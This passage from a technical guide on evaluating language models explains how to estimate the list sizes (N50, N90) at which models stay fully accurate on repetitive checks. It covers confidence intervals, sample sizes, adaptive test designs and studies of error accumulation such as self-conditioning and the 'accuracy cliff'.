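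The evaluator also has to read N50 and N90 from S(N), which includes lapses, because these thresholds describe how often a user gets a fully correct answer. *The Psychometric Function II*, by Wichmann and Hill, takes the threshold from F, which excludes lapses, because they are a nuisance in vision research. For the model with 5% extra failures, F falls to 0.9 at N = 25, but S(N) falls to 0.9 at N = 15. Reading from F would even give an N90 for a model that has none because its lapses keep S(N) below 0.9 at every N.

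### Intervals

An estimate of N90 needs an interval to show its uncertainty, and one good way to compute it is the *profile likelihood*. The evaluator fixes N90 at a trial value, refits the other parameters and notes how far the log-likelihood falls below its maximum. The 95% interval contains every trial value for which the drop is less than 1.92. For the Weibull fit to the invented results, this method gives 89 to 113 for N50 and 19 to 31 for N90. Relative to the estimate, the N90 interval is about twice as wide as the N50 interval, even with 600 runs.

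Many programs report an interval of the estimate plus or minus about two standard errors, which is quicker to compute. Hu and Smyth use the likelihood comparison to test the slope because the test that corresponds to this interval has less power and performs poorly in small samples.

Both methods treat every run as independent evidence, which is wrong if the evaluator runs the same prompts several times. In the extreme case, a model always succeeds on some prompts and always fails on the others, so five runs on each of 20 prompts give no more information than one run on each. Zhao cites Nguyen and Fithian's finding that, in METR's data, repeated runs of the same task had the same outcome in 83% of cases, compared with about 60% expected if the runs were independent.

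The usual way to estimate confidence intervals for N50 and N90 is to bootstrap over prompts. The program resamples the prompts at each size with replacement, keeps all the runs for each prompt together, and refits the curve. After several hundred repetitions, the middle 95% of the estimates for each threshold form its interval. If prompts differ in difficulty, resampling individual runs instead would make the intervals too narrow.

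The bootstrap fails when a model makes no mistakes. Resampling 36 successes in 36 runs always gives 36 successes, so the interval has no width, as if the success rate were known to be exactly 100%.

### When there is no estimate

Suppose a model gets all 20 lists of 40 sums right. The best-fitting error rate is then zero and the best-fitting N50 is infinite. Hu and Smyth handle the corresponding case, in which no culture responds, with an exact one-sided limit. Under the geometric model, the probability of no errors is (1-p)^M, where M is the total number of checks, here 800. Setting this equal to 0.05 gives the largest error rate compatible with the data, about 3/M or 0.37%. The evaluator can then report with 95% confidence that N50 is above 185 and N90 is above 28.

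The second limit is below 40, the size the model was tested on, even though the model never failed. Without assuming a curve, we can conclude from 20 successes in 20 runs only that the success rate at N = 40 is probably above 86%, which isn't enough to place N90 above 40.

According to Hu and Smyth, users of older software had to invent one positive culture to get any result. In their example, inventing one would have raised the upper limit on the active fraction from 1 in 701 to 1 in 284. Adding a fictitious failure to a perfect test record would distort its thresholds in the same way.

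If all 20 runs fail instead, the success rate at N = 40 is probably below 14%, so N50 is below 40, or below about 14 if the geometric model holds. But a low ceiling could also cause these failures, so the evaluator should rule that out first. Yang and Wang describe this ambiguity for Claude Opus 4.8, which accepted all 20 impossible beams in their main test, including some loaded 30% beyond collapse. The model may fail to reject impossible designs however extreme they are, or its threshold may be 30% or more. Both explanations fit the counts almost equally well.

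The fit also breaks down under *perfect separation*. If every run succeeds up to N = 50 and every run fails from N = 100, the likelihood keeps rising as the curve gets steeper, and any threshold between 50 and 100 fits equally well. Some programs report an arbitrary value in that gap without a warning. Yang and Wang encountered perfect separation with Claude Fable 5.1, which rejected none of six beams that were 0.03% beyond the limit and all six that were 0.1% beyond it. The width of their fitted curve hit the smallest value they allowed, and the fit couldn't determine where between the two margins the step lay.

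For such cases, they report a *bracket*, a range between two neighbouring tested margins that requires no curve. The upper end is the smallest margin for which a model rejects at least half of the impossible designs at that margin and at every larger one. For list sizes, the equivalent bracket starts at the largest size for which at least half the runs succeed at that size and at every smaller one, and ends at the next size tested. In the invented results, the bracket is 100 to 200 for N50 and, using 90% instead of half, 25 to 50 for N90.

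A bracket can be fragile when there are few runs, and it is not a confidence interval. Claude Haiku 5.5 has a bracket of 1% to 3% for beams because it rejected exactly two of four at each margin from 3% up. One more miss at the largest margin would have left it without a bracket. Fable 5.1 showed a clean step in one set of problems but not in the other two. Beyond the bracket from the pooled data, it missed 1 of 24 impossible beams in that set, but 5 of 20 and 3 of 8 in the others.

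Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6.1-Sol and GPT-6-Astra each rejected all 36 impossible beams in the main and fine-grained tests, down to a margin of 0.01%. Yang and Wang therefore report only that these models' thresholds are at or below 0.01%. They label any fitted parameter "not estimable" if the data do not constrain it. Even this bound is weakly supported, because only four of the 36 beams were at the 0.01% margin, and four successes in four attempts are compatible with a true rate as low as 47%.

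If a model still succeeds in well over half the runs with lists of 200 sums, the largest size in the test, its result is "N50 above 200". In survival analysis, such a value is called *censored*. An evaluator who compares models should keep the "above", because treating 200 as a measurement would understate the lead of the best models.

### A direct test of independence

A slope of 1.36 rules out the geometric model but doesn't show which of its two assumptions is wrong. If the scoring program records the verdict on each check, not just whether the whole answer was right, the evaluator can test independence separately at each size. If errors are independent, the rate of flawless answers should equal the product of the accuracies on the individual checks. Harada and colleagues made this comparison for formatting instructions, and the previous section describes their results.

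In the invented results, 50 of 100 lists of 100 sums were flawless. Suppose the 10,000 verdicts in all 100 lists include 69 errors, spread evenly over the positions in the list. The accuracy per check is then 99.31%, and 0.9931^100 is 50%, which matches the observed rate. Now suppose there are 150 errors. The accuracy is 98.5%, and independent errors would leave only 22% of the lists flawless. Since 50% were flawless, the errors are concentrated in the other half, at an average of three per list. Using 98.5% in the geometric formula would give an N50 of 46, less than half the true value of 100.

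If some positions in the list are harder than others, the evaluator should predict the share of flawless lists by multiplying the accuracies at each position instead of raising the average accuracy to the power N. Shuffling the results shows whether the gap between the predicted and actual shares is larger than chance would produce. For each position, a program randomly reassigns the right and wrong marks among the runs, which preserves the accuracy at that position but breaks any link between errors at different positions. It then counts the flawless lists. If hardly any of a thousand shuffles produce as many flawless lists as the model did, the errors are clustered.

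As with the formatting instructions, the accuracies have to come from lists of the same size, and the comparison is uninformative where success is close to 0% or 100%. If the product of the accuracies matches the observed success rate at every list size but the slope is still well above 1, the errors are independent and the error rate per check must be rising with list length.

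## How many runs are needed and at which sizes

A model that gets every verdict right in 10 out of 10 runs may have a true success rate of only 69% at that list size. A model with that rate would produce ten successes in a row about 2.5% of the time, so 69% is the lower end of the exact two-sided 95% interval. Ten perfect runs therefore don't show that the list size is below N90.

To claim with 95% confidence (one-sided) that the success rate is at least 90%, an evaluator needs 29 successes in 29 runs. The minimum is 29 because a model with a true rate of exactly 90% has a 4.7% chance of 29 straight successes, but a 5.2% chance of 28. One failure raises the requirement to 46 runs, and two raise it to 61. A model with a true success rate of 95% has only a 23% chance of 29 straight successes, so a failure among the 29 doesn't show that the rate is below 90%.

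It takes more runs to show that a model falls short. Suppose the true rate is 80%, and the evaluator wants an 80% chance of rejecting the hypothesis that it is 90%, in a two-sided test at the 5% level. The usual approximation gives

n = (1.96 × √(0.9 × 0.1) + 0.84 × √(0.8 × 0.2))² / 0.1²

or about 86 runs. If the true rate is 85%, the number rises to about 316.

Comparing two models takes more runs because both success rates are uncertain. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) gives a formula for the number of questions needed. For success rates of 90% and 80% on separate lists, it gives about 200 runs per model. Giving both models the same lists and analysing the difference on each list lowers the number if the models tend to fail on the same lists. In Miller's example, detecting a difference of 3 percentage points takes 969 questions, but the correlation of 0.5 that Miller assumes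 between the models' scores would actually reduce this to 727.

### The most informative size

These counts apply to one list size at a time. Under the geometric model, runs at any size can be used to estimate the same error rate p, so the evaluator can pick the size that gives the most precise estimate.

Let x = -N ln(1-p), which for small p is close to Np, the expected number of errors in the list. The success rate is then e^(-x). If p rises by 1%, x also rises by about 1% and the success rate falls by about 0.01 × x e^(-x). A single run has only two outcomes, with a variance of e^(-x)(1 - e^(-x)). Its *information* about the logarithm of p is the squared sensitivity divided by this variance:

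(x e^(-x))² / (e^(-x)(1 - e^(-x))) = x² / (e^x - 1)

With n runs, the standard error of log p is 1/√(nI), where I is the information each run gives about log p. N50 and N90 are inversely proportional to -ln(1-p), so their logarithms have the same standard error as log p.

| Success rate | Size relative to N50 | Information per run | Runs needed to match one at the best size |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.15 | 0.10 | 6.5 |
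| 80% | 0.32 | 0.20 | 3.3 |
| 50% | 1 | 0.48 | 1.3 |
| 20% | 2.3 | 0.65 | 1 |
| 5% | 4.3 | 0.47 | 1.4 |
| 1% | 6.6 | 0.21 | 3.0 |

A run gives the most information at x = 1.59, where the model succeeds about 20% of the time. If the geometric model holds, the most efficient way to measure N90 is therefore to use lists about 15 times that length.

Twenty runs at the best size give a 95% interval from the estimate divided by 1.7 to the estimate times 1.7. With 100 runs, this *error factor* falls to 1.3. If those 100 runs are at N90 instead of the best size, the error factor is 1.9.

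This result comes from microbiology. In *Sampling Errors in the Determination of Bacterial or Virus Density* (1939), Haldane showed that a dilution experiment is most accurate when samples contain 1.59 virus particles on average, which leaves 20.3% of them free of infection. An infection-free sample corresponds to a run without errors. Haldane cites Fisher's *On the Mathematical Foundations of Theoretical Statistics* (1922) for the optimum. In the vaccine data that Haldane reanalysed, the dose that infected 58 of 69 samples contributed 29% of the information from all seven doses, more than any other.

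The evaluator doesn't know N50 in advance and may miss the best list length, so it is safer to guess too short than too long. Lists half the ideal length still give 80% of the maximum information, and lists a quarter of that length give 50%. Lists twice the ideal length give 68%, but lists four times that length give only 11% because the model fails nearly all of them.

The 20% rule also assumes that every run uses the same number of tokens. If token use is proportional to the number of sums, one run at the best size uses as many tokens as 15 runs at N90, but the 15 runs together give 2.3 times as much information. An evaluator who is limited by tokens rather than by the number of runs should use shorter lists.

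### When the shape of the curve is in doubt

If the geometric model is wrong, even a precise estimate of p gives the wrong N90. Testing the model takes far fewer runs at sizes well above N50 than near N90. Suppose N50 is known, and the true curve is either geometric or log-logistic with b = 1. At the geometric N90, the success rate is 90% under the geometric curve and 86.8% under the log-logistic curve, and detecting this difference with 80% power takes about 750 runs. At four times N50, the rates are 6% and 20%, and about 35 runs are enough.

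An evaluator can also check the geometric model by calculating p separately from the success rate at each size. Haldane did this with the virus data to test whether one particle is enough to cause an infection. When he assumed that one was enough, the estimated density showed no clear trend from low to high doses. When he assumed that infection takes two, the estimate fell by about two thirds between the lowest and highest doses, which ruled out the two-particle hypothesis. In the invented results from the first section, the implied p rises steadily from 0.2% for lists of 5 sums to 0.9% for lists of 200.

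Long lists are impractical for detecting a ceiling, however. Suppose 5% of runs fail for reasons unrelated to the sums. At four times N50, this lowers the geometric success rate from 6.25% to 5.94%, a change that would take more than 46,000 runs to detect. Very short lists reveal a ceiling with far fewer runs. If N50 is 100, then out of 100 lists of two sums, about five would fail for unrelated reasons and only one or two because of errors in the sums.

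If the shape is unknown and only N90 matters, most runs should be close to N90, even though each gives little information. The resulting interval is wider than it would be if the evaluator assumed the geometric model.

### Scoring every check

So far, each run has counted only as a success or a failure. A program that compares every verdict with the correct one can also record the number and position of the errors. If errors are independent and p is constant, the information per run is about x when all errors are counted and 1 - e^(-x) when only the position of the first error is recorded.

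| Size | Success or failure only | Position of first error | All errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| N90 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.11 |
| N50 | 0.48 | 0.50 | 0.69 |
| 2.3 × N50 | 0.65 | 0.80 | 1.59 |
| 4 × N50 | 0.51 | 0.94 | 2.77 |

At N90, counting every error adds only 5%, because a list that short rarely has more than one error. The gain is 44% at N50 and more than fivefold at four times N50, where a failed run could contain one error or six. Bacteriologists face the same choice. *Estimation of bacterial densities from dilution series* notes that recording only whether bacteria grow in a sample is much less precise than counting colonies, but is simpler and works where counting isn't feasible.

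The extra precision is misleading if errors cluster. In the previous section's example, 150 errors in 10,000 verdicts implied an N50 of 46 when the true value was 100. The position of the first error is safer to use because later mistakes that the first one caused don't affect it. To estimate p from it, the evaluator divides the number of failed runs by the total number of checks up to and including each run's first error.

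For example, suppose a model does 20 runs of 200 sums each. Sixteen runs contain an error, and the first error in those runs comes at position 70 on average. The failed runs contribute 16 × 70 = 1,120 checks, and the error-free runs contribute 4 × 200 = 800. The estimated error rate p is therefore 16/1,920, or 0.83% per check. This estimate still assumes that the error rate is the same at every position.

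### Fresh lists or repeated runs

With a budget of 100 runs, an evaluator could run 100 different lists once each or 20 lists five times each. Miller's analysis shows why the second option gives a less precise average score. The score's variance comes from differences in difficulty between questions and from randomness in the model's answers to each question, and repeating questions reduces only the variance from randomness.

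Suppose the chance of success is spread evenly from 0 to 100% across lists of the same size. The variance between lists is then 1/12, and the average variance within a list is 1/6. Miller calculates that answering every question (here, a list) twice instead of once lowers the variance of the estimated success rate by a third, and that no number of repetitions can lower it by more than two thirds. Doubling the number of questions would halve the variance with the same number of runs as answering each question twice. In this example, running 20 lists five times each gives an estimate only about as precise as 43 runs, each on a different list.

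A program can easily generate new lists of sums, so the evaluator should normally use each list once. Running the same lists repeatedly can show whether some are harder than others, but it is an inefficient way to estimate N50 or N90.

When repetition is unavoidable, perhaps because someone had to write the prompts by hand, the analysis should use *clustered standard errors*. Miller takes the formula from the social sciences:

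clustered SE² = ordinary SE² + (1/n²) × Σ (s_i - s̄)(s_j - s̄)

Here n is the total number of runs, s_i is 1 if run i succeeds and 0 if it fails, and s̄ is the average of the s_i. The sum covers all ordered pairs of different runs on the same list. In the previous section's extreme case, where the five runs on each of 20 lists all have the same outcome, the ordinary standard error is 5 percentage points and the clustered one is 11 if the model succeeds on half the lists.

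The Python library *evalci* (2026) implements this calculation. Its documentation cites Miller for the claim that allowing for repeated runs can more than triple the standard error. Miller's figure of 3.05 comes from a related but different problem, a reading test with several different questions about each passage.

Lowering the temperature, the setting that controls randomness in a model's output, doesn't solve the problem. Miller warns that it can turn randomness in the answers to each question into differences between questions. The model may always pass a list it would otherwise pass 60% of the time, and always fail one it would otherwise pass 40% of the time. In Miller's example, this triples the variance that repetition can't remove. Answers can also vary at temperature zero. When Dai and Fan repeated part of their counting test five times with Claude Sonnet 4.6 at that setting, its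 estimated capacity ranged from 370 to 424.

### Choosing sizes during the test

The best sizes to test depend on how steeply success declines. Under the geometric model, success falls from 80% to 20% over a range twice as wide as N50. In Dai and Fan's repeated counting tests, the same fall usually happened over a range about a tenth of the model's capacity. Counting runs at 2.3 times N50, where the geometric model predicts 20% success, would almost all fail.

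For a Weibull curve of known shape k, the most informative size is still the one with 20% success, which is 2.3^(1/k) times N50. Aiming for a success rate is therefore better than aiming for a fixed multiple of N50, but it requires adjusting the sizes as results come in.

The simplest method is a *staircase*. The evaluator uses a longer list after each success and a shorter one after each failure, for example by multiplying or dividing the size by 1.5. The sizes soon settle around N50, where both moves are equally likely. To settle near N90 instead, the evaluator can lengthen the list only after six successes in a row and shorten it after any failure. The sizes then settle where the model has a 50% chance of six successes in a row, which corresponds to an 89% success rate per run. This staircase moves up slowly because each step up takes at least six runs.

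A Bayesian procedure uses all the earlier results to choose the next size. It starts with a set of possible curves and a probability for each, and updates the probabilities after every run. Suppose the set contains only two geometric curves, with N50 at 50 and 200, and they start out equally likely. If the model then succeeds on a list of 100 sums, the probability of the second curve rises from 50% to 74%. For each possible next size, the procedure calculates how much a run would reduce the uncertainty about N90 on average, then picks the size with the largest reduction. The set should include curves of different shapes and with different ceilings. If it contains only geometric curves, the procedure will keep choosing long lists and never detect that the geometric model is wrong.

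Hariri, Samandar and colleagues, in *Don’t Pass@𝑘*, apply Bayesian updating to success rates on a fixed set of questions. With a uniform prior, which treats all success rates as equally likely, ten successes in ten runs give an estimate of 92% and a 95% interval from 72% to almost 100%. They suggest adding runs until the interval narrows to a width chosen in advance. Their method doesn't choose list sizes, but the same stopping rule could apply to an interval for N90. Stopping as soon as the result looks good, instead of at a set width, would bias the estimate.

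The first version of Dai and Fan's counting study used an adaptive method they call a randomised ladder. It started with 16 sequences of random lengths within 20% of 32 items. If the average error in the model's counts was below 5% of 32, the test moved on to longer sequences. Otherwise, it searched for the boundary between the longest level passed and the shortest level failed. The random lengths prevented a model from passing by guessing, since one that always answered "32" would be off by 10% on average. Dai and Fan tested 126 model variants this way, and testing the commercial models cost only about US$200 in total.

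This ladder doesn't measure N50, because it uses the size of the errors instead of the share of exact answers. A model that is off by one on every sequence of 100 items has an average error of 1% and passes without a single correct count. Another model could get 15 of 16 counts exactly right and still fail because its one wrong answer is off by 80. An evaluator could adapt the ladder by requiring at least half the answers at each level to be exact.

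Even then, 16 runs are too few for a firm decision. A model with a true success rate of 60% would get fewer than half of them right 14% of the time, and the search for the boundary would then continue only among shorter lists. The ladder works well for choosing sizes, but the evaluator should estimate the thresholds by fitting a curve to all the runs.

Dai and Fan dropped the ladder in the later version of the study. They tested every length once, starting from one item, and stopped when the results had clearly changed from mostly right to mostly wrong. They defined the capacity as the boundary that best separated the two ranges. This used far more runs than necessary. When they refitted the boundary with only every fifth run, it moved by a median of just two items.

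The repeated scans also show that an interval from one scan can be much too narrow. For Gemini 3.7 Flash, the original interval was 350 to 373, but five later scans that started from short sequences put the boundary at 290, 346, 370, 386 and 394. Letting the results determine when to stop caused a smaller problem. In simulations, nominal 95% intervals from such tests contained the true boundary 90% to 92% of the time, compared with 94% when the number of runs was fixed in advance. Before relying on an interval from an adaptive test, an evaluator should simulate the whole procedure, including its stopping rule.

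### Searching for rare failures

Choosing sizes adaptively doesn't help much when failures are very rare. Measuring a failure rate of 1 in 100,000 with a standard error of a tenth of that rate takes about 10 million runs. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability*, reduce this number by concentrating on inputs that are likely to cause failures.

Researchers generated about 100,000 variants of each of nine school mathematics problems by changing the names and numbers. A few values caused most of the failures. In one problem about juggling balls, 82% of gpt-oss-20b's failures at low reasoning effort occurred when the fraction of blue balls was 2/7. The researchers' program starts with a uniform sample, finds the values that appear most often in failures, and samples them more often in the next round. After ten rounds, it weights each result to correct for the uneven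 sampling.

Suppose 5% of lists of sums contain a kind of sum that makes the model fail 40% of the time, and the model fails on 0.1% of the other lists. The overall failure rate is about 2.1%. If the evaluator draws half the test lists from the difficult 5%, each result from those lists gets a weight of 0.05/0.5 = 0.1, and each result from the others gets a weight of 0.95/0.5 = 1.9. The weighted average still estimates the overall rate, but needs only about a sixth as many runs for the same precision.

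Kim and colleagues report savings of up to 156 times, but that figure comes from running Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite on one problem. For the other combinations of problem and model, the savings ranged from almost nothing to about 17 times. They also used the method to show that models with over 99.9% accuracy on the same problem had failure rates that differed by a factor of 2.4.

This saving may not carry over to N50 and N90. Kim and colleagues scored the majority answer from several attempts, which removes random slips and leaves errors caused by specific inputs. The factor of 156 came from using 16 attempts per answer and counting them as one run. With four attempts per answer, the saving on the same problem was about 6%. Kim and colleagues expect the method to work less well with single attempts, and N50 and N90 apply to single attempts. The method may be useful for thresholds such as N99.9,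 where failures are rare enough to justify the search, but ordinary runs near N50 already produce plenty of failures.

### A test plan for 120 runs

With 120 runs, an evaluator who doesn't want to assume the geometric model could divide them as follows:

| Runs | List size | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | Staircase starting at 10 sums | Rough estimate of N50 |
| 30 | 2 sums | Ceiling |
| 50 | A quarter of the rough N50 | N90 |
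| 20 | Three times the rough N50 | Shape of the curve |

For the staircase, the evaluator doubles the list size until the first failure, then multiplies it by 1.5 after each success and divides it by 1.5 after each failure. If the model succeeds at 10, 20, 40 and 80 sums but fails at 160, the next list has 107. The geometric mean of the sizes after the first failure is the rough N50. If this estimate is about 100, the remaining runs use lists of 2, 25 and 300 sums.

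The evaluator should run those 100 lists in random order so that an update to the model during the test doesn't affect only one size. Every run needs a new list, and the program should record each verdict. If the model passes all 30 short lists, the ceiling is above 90% with 95% confidence. If it fails two or more, N90 may not exist, and the evaluator should check the failed answers for formatting problems before continuing.

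After ten runs at each of the two larger sizes, the evaluator should check whether the curve is steep. If all ten lists of 25 sums succeed and all ten lists of 300 fail, the evaluator should use sizes closer to N50 for the remaining runs, such as 50 and 170 sums. A geometric curve would produce this pattern only about 5% of the time.

At the planned sizes, the test uses about 9,000 sums, 6,000 of them in the 20 longest lists. Someone with a tight token budget could shorten those lists to 200 sums and accept a weaker test of the curve's shape.

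If the true curve is geometric but the evaluator fits a Weibull curve, the expected error factor is about 1.5 for N50 and 2.2 for N90. With an N50 of roughly 100, N90 would be 15, with an interval from about 7 to 33. Using all 120 runs at the 20% point and assuming a geometric curve would lower both factors to 1.25. Without that assumption, lowering the N90 factor to 1.5 takes about 480 runs.

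## When the error rate per check rises with the number of checks

The invented results from the first section fall too steeply for the geometric model, and a Weibull curve fitted to them has a shape k of 1.36. For a Weibull curve, the average error rate per check is proportional to N^(k-1), so with this k, doubling the length of the list raises it by 28%. If the error rate is directly proportional to N, k is 2 and S(N) = exp(-cN²) for some constant c.

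The error rate may rise because lines further down the list are harder, or because a longer list makes every line harder, including the first. S(N) can look the same in both cases, but the positions of the errors differ. In the invented results, 3% of the ten-line lists contain an error. If only position matters, the first ten lines of a 200-line list will also contain an error in 3% of runs. If only total length matters, they will contain an error in about 8.5% of runs, because all 200 lines share the higher error rate.

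A slope close to 1 doesn't rule out a rising error rate, because differences in difficulty between prompts bend the curve the other way.

### Interference between checks

Under the geometric model, the share of instructions a language model follows stays at 1-p however many it receives. If this share falls, the error rate per check must have risen. In the experiment by Harada and colleagues described earlier, GPT-4o had a 6% error rate when given a single formatting instruction. At that rate, it would have followed all ten instructions in 54% of its answers, but it did so in 21%.

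Kutomanov reports that Harada and colleagues also predicted the rate of flawless answers with a logistic regression on the number of instructions alone. Its error was about 10%, even for combinations of instructions it was not fitted on. This is accurate enough for a rough forecast within the tested range of one to ten instructions, but not for finding N90, where a few percentage points matter.

IFScale, a test by Jaroslawicz and colleagues that Kutomanov also summarises, goes up to 500 instructions. Each instruction is to include a particular word in a business report. The best of 20 models followed 68% of them at the maximum, and most errors at high densities were omissions. The share of instructions followed declined in three ways:

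| Form of decline | Models |
|---|---|
| Threshold: almost flawless up to a critical number, then a rapid and unstable fall | o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro |
| Linear | GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4 |
| Exponential | GPT-4o, Llama 4 Scout |

The "exponential" decline describes the share of instructions followed, not the rate of flawless answers, so it differs from the geometric model. If the share is e^(-cN) and errors are independent, the rate of flawless answers is that share to the power N, or e^(-cN²). Linear and exponential declines look different at hundreds of instructions, but a linear decline from 100% can lead to almost the same curve near N50, because the share is still high there. An N50 of 50 instructions, for example, requires the model to follow 98.6% of them.

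In IFScale, the effect of an instruction's position also depended on the number of instructions. With few instructions, errors were about as common in the last third of the list as in the first. At 150 to 200 instructions, they were clearly more common in the last third, and at the highest counts they were evenly spread again.

More instructions usually mean a longer prompt, so length alone could explain the higher error rate. Kutomanov cites an experiment by Wang and Sun that holds input length fixed. A model reads a stream of updates to several named values and must report the latest value of each. Llama 4 Maverick was right almost 100% of the time when it tracked two names and less than 5% of the time when it tracked 46. Similar items therefore interfere with each other even when the input length stays the same.

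Length has its own effect, as Shan, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Targeted Retrieval, Compact Representations*, show by varying it separately. They hid up to 20 short records in passages of essay text and asked models to count them. A reasoning version of Ministral 3 8B counted five records correctly in 97% of runs when the passage had 1,000 tokens and in 70% when it had 20,000. For reasoning models, the study suggests the approximation

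S(N) = (1-γ)^N

where γ is the chance of an error on one record and depends on the length of the passage. In the Ministral example, γ rises from about 0.7% to 6.9%. These are rough values from 30 runs each, but they show why an evaluator who adds more checks to a prompt may not get a geometric curve. The error rate can be the same for every check within a prompt and still rise from one prompt length to the next.

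Kutomanov designed the word-replacement test from the first section to measure such effects separately. Each rule requires replacing one single-token word with another in a meaningless text, so the meaning of the text doesn't make any rule harder. The statistical model has separate terms for text length, word position, the density of words to replace, the number of rules and each rule's position in the list. The data cover 642,430 replacements by GPT-4o mini in 2,958 requests.

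At full replacement density, GPT-4o mini could handle only 18 or 19 rules with 95% of its replacements correct, about half the 37 or 38 given in the first section. Load therefore depends on replacement density as well as the number of rules. Both limits are based on the share of individual replacements that are correct, and whole answers become unreliable with far fewer rules. The results cover only GPT-4o mini, a small and now old model, so other models may have different limits and respond differently to density.

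### Errors that provoke later errors

A model might also make more mistakes late in a task because it has already made some. Sinha and colleagues tested this with a task that requires no planning or outside knowledge. The prompt contains a dictionary that assigns each of 100 common words a number from -99 to 99. On each turn, the model receives one word, looks up its number and adds it to a running total.

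In the main experiment, models from the Qwen3 and Gemma3 families had to answer without reasoning first. All but the two smallest were nearly perfect on the first turn. However, even the best, Qwen3-32B, had an N50 below 15 turns, while a constant error rate of 1% would give an N50 of 69. The models made almost no errors when looking up numbers and adding pairs of numbers were tested separately. Errors built up slowly when the models kept a running total of numbers they were given directly, and faster when they also had to look the numbers up.

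Sinha and colleagues scored each turn by whether the model updated its previous total correctly, even if that total was already wrong. Accuracy by this measure fell as the task went on. To find out why, they replaced the model's earlier answers with artificial ones, controlled how many were wrong, and measured accuracy at turn 100.

Even with an entirely correct history, the smaller models were less accurate at turn 100 than at the start, which is an effect of length. The largest models tested, Kimi-K2, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3-235B, were nearly perfect. But as the share of planted errors in the history rose, accuracy fell in both small and large models. Sinha and colleagues call this *self-conditioning*. They suggest that models trained to predict likely text continue the pattern of mistakes in their history.

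Self-conditioning begins only after the first mistake, so it doesn't lower S(N) in a task where every answer is final. The hazard is one minus the accuracy after a correct history. It rises with length for the smaller models but hardly at all over 100 turns for the largest ones.

When an agent's early mistakes are repairable, the effect can still make it fail the task. Sinha and colleagues read annotated failures from three agent benchmarks and found patterns resembling self-conditioning in about 20% of those from GAIA, 33% from WebShop and 48% from ALFWorld. These estimates are rough because whether a step in such tasks is correct is often a matter of judgement.

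Reasoning before each answer removed the effect in the Qwen3 models trained to reason. Their accuracy at turn 100 was stable even when every answer in the history was wrong. Reinforcement learning may have trained these models to produce a correct result instead of a likely continuation. The stability may also have come from the setup, which deleted the reasoning from earlier turns, so the models worked out each turn afresh. Their reasoning did not refer to previous answers.

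Other remedies were less reliable:

- Prompting Gemma3 models to think step by step did not remove self-conditioning. This test is hard to interpret, because the planted errors needed fabricated reasoning to go with them.
- Telling models to recheck the running total at every turn helped Gemma3 at first, but the extra text soon filled its context window. The Qwen3 reasoning models gained almost nothing and sometimes made new arithmetic errors while rechecking.
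- Showing Gemma3 12B only the most recent turns improved its accuracy. This works because the next total depends only on the previous one, which isn't true of many other tasks.

Reasoning also greatly increased how many numbers a model could add in a single turn. Sinha and colleagues measured the most numbers a model could add with at least 80% of its answers right, which is an N80. Without reasoning, DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi-K2 could not get past six. Among reasoning models from 2025, the N80 was 120 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 384 for Grok 4, 432 for Claude 4 Sonnet and 2,176 for GPT-5. An N80 of 2,176 corresponds to an average error rate of about 1 in 10,000 per number, but we would need results at other sizes to tell whether that rate is constant.

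### The accuracy cliff

In *How Focused Are LLMs?*, Hou, Zhou and colleagues (2025) measured how the success rate changed with input length on three repetitive tasks. The simplest was replacing every letter in a string with the next letter of a short alphabet. The others were adding two long numbers and multiplying two strings of quantum operators symbol by symbol. They tested Grok 4, Claude 4 Sonnet, GPT-5 and the Pro and Flash versions of Gemini 2.5, all without access to code or the web. The success rate stayed close to 100% for short inputs, then dropped sharply at a length that was typically between 10 and 100.

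They describe this "accuracy cliff" with the formula

S(N) = exp(-β₀ N α^(N-1))

β₀ is the error rate for a single symbol, and each extra symbol in the string multiplies every symbol's error rate by α. If α = 1, the formula reduces to exponential decay. If α is above 1, the exponent itself grows exponentially, which is why Hou and colleagues call the drop double-exponential.

If β₀ is 0.1% and α is 1.05, the model gets every symbol right in 95% of 20-symbol strings, 76% of 40-symbol strings, 34% of 60-symbol strings and 2% of 80-symbol strings. N50 is about 53, compared with 693 if the error rate stayed at 0.1%.

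Hou and colleagues estimate the position of the cliff as 1 + log(1/β₀)/log α, the length at which β₀ α^(N-1) reaches 1. This is too long to use as an N50. In the example it is 143, where the chance of a flawless string is practically zero. To compare models, they instead use the length at which S(N) is 0.5.

They explain the rising error rate with a model from statistical physics. Each symbol of the output has the value +1 if it is right and -1 if it is wrong. A field of strength h, which represents the prompt, favours the value +1. Each pair of symbols also has a random coupling, which makes their values more likely to agree or more likely to differ. The couplings follow a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation J₀. Physicists use the same equations, the Sherrington–Kirkpatrick model, for magnets with disordered interactions.

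A short calculation shows how this leads to the formula. If all other symbols are right, the odds that a given symbol is wrong are

e^(-2h - 2g)

where g is the sum of its N-1 couplings. The average of g is zero, but its variance is (N-1)J₀², so very unfavourable sums become more common in longer strings. An unfavourable sum raises the odds by more than an equally favourable one lowers them. The average odds are therefore e^(-2h) × e^(2J₀²(N-1)), which has the form β₀ α^(N-1). Hou and colleagues reach the same growth for weak couplings by a longer route, then adjust the exponent to cover stronger ones. They describe the final expression as an empirical one "motivated by" their expansion.

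The fit is not good evidence that interactions of this kind cause the errors, because any process that raises the error rate by a fixed percentage per symbol would produce the same curve. The theory also doesn't match the experiment exactly, since it uses the geometric mean of the success probabilities, while the share of successful runs is an ordinary average. If half the strings have a 90% chance of success and half have 10%, the ordinary average is 50% but the geometric mean is 30%.

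Splitting the task is a better test of whether the error rate depends on length. Under the geometric model, dividing 60 symbols into three separate prompts of 20 doesn't change the overall success rate, because the product of the three success rates is still (1-p)^60. In the example above, by contrast, splitting would raise the success rate from 34% to 86%.

Hou and colleagues tried this on operator strings with the two Gemini models. They used the curve for the undivided task to predict the success rate with the task split into two or three parts, without fitting anything new. Both models matched the prediction when the score ignored the overall phase, a factor the model has to carry along the whole string. When the phase also had to be right, Gemini 2.5 Pro still matched the prediction but Flash fell below it, which they attribute to extra errors in dividing and recombining the work.

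This result supports the view that the error rate per check depends on length, but it doesn't support any particular explanation, since every theory with the same S(N) predicts the same gain. A user may be able to handle a contract that is too long for one prompt by splitting it into sections. Splitting doesn't change the model's N50, because the combined answer comes from several runs.

### Small internal errors that add up

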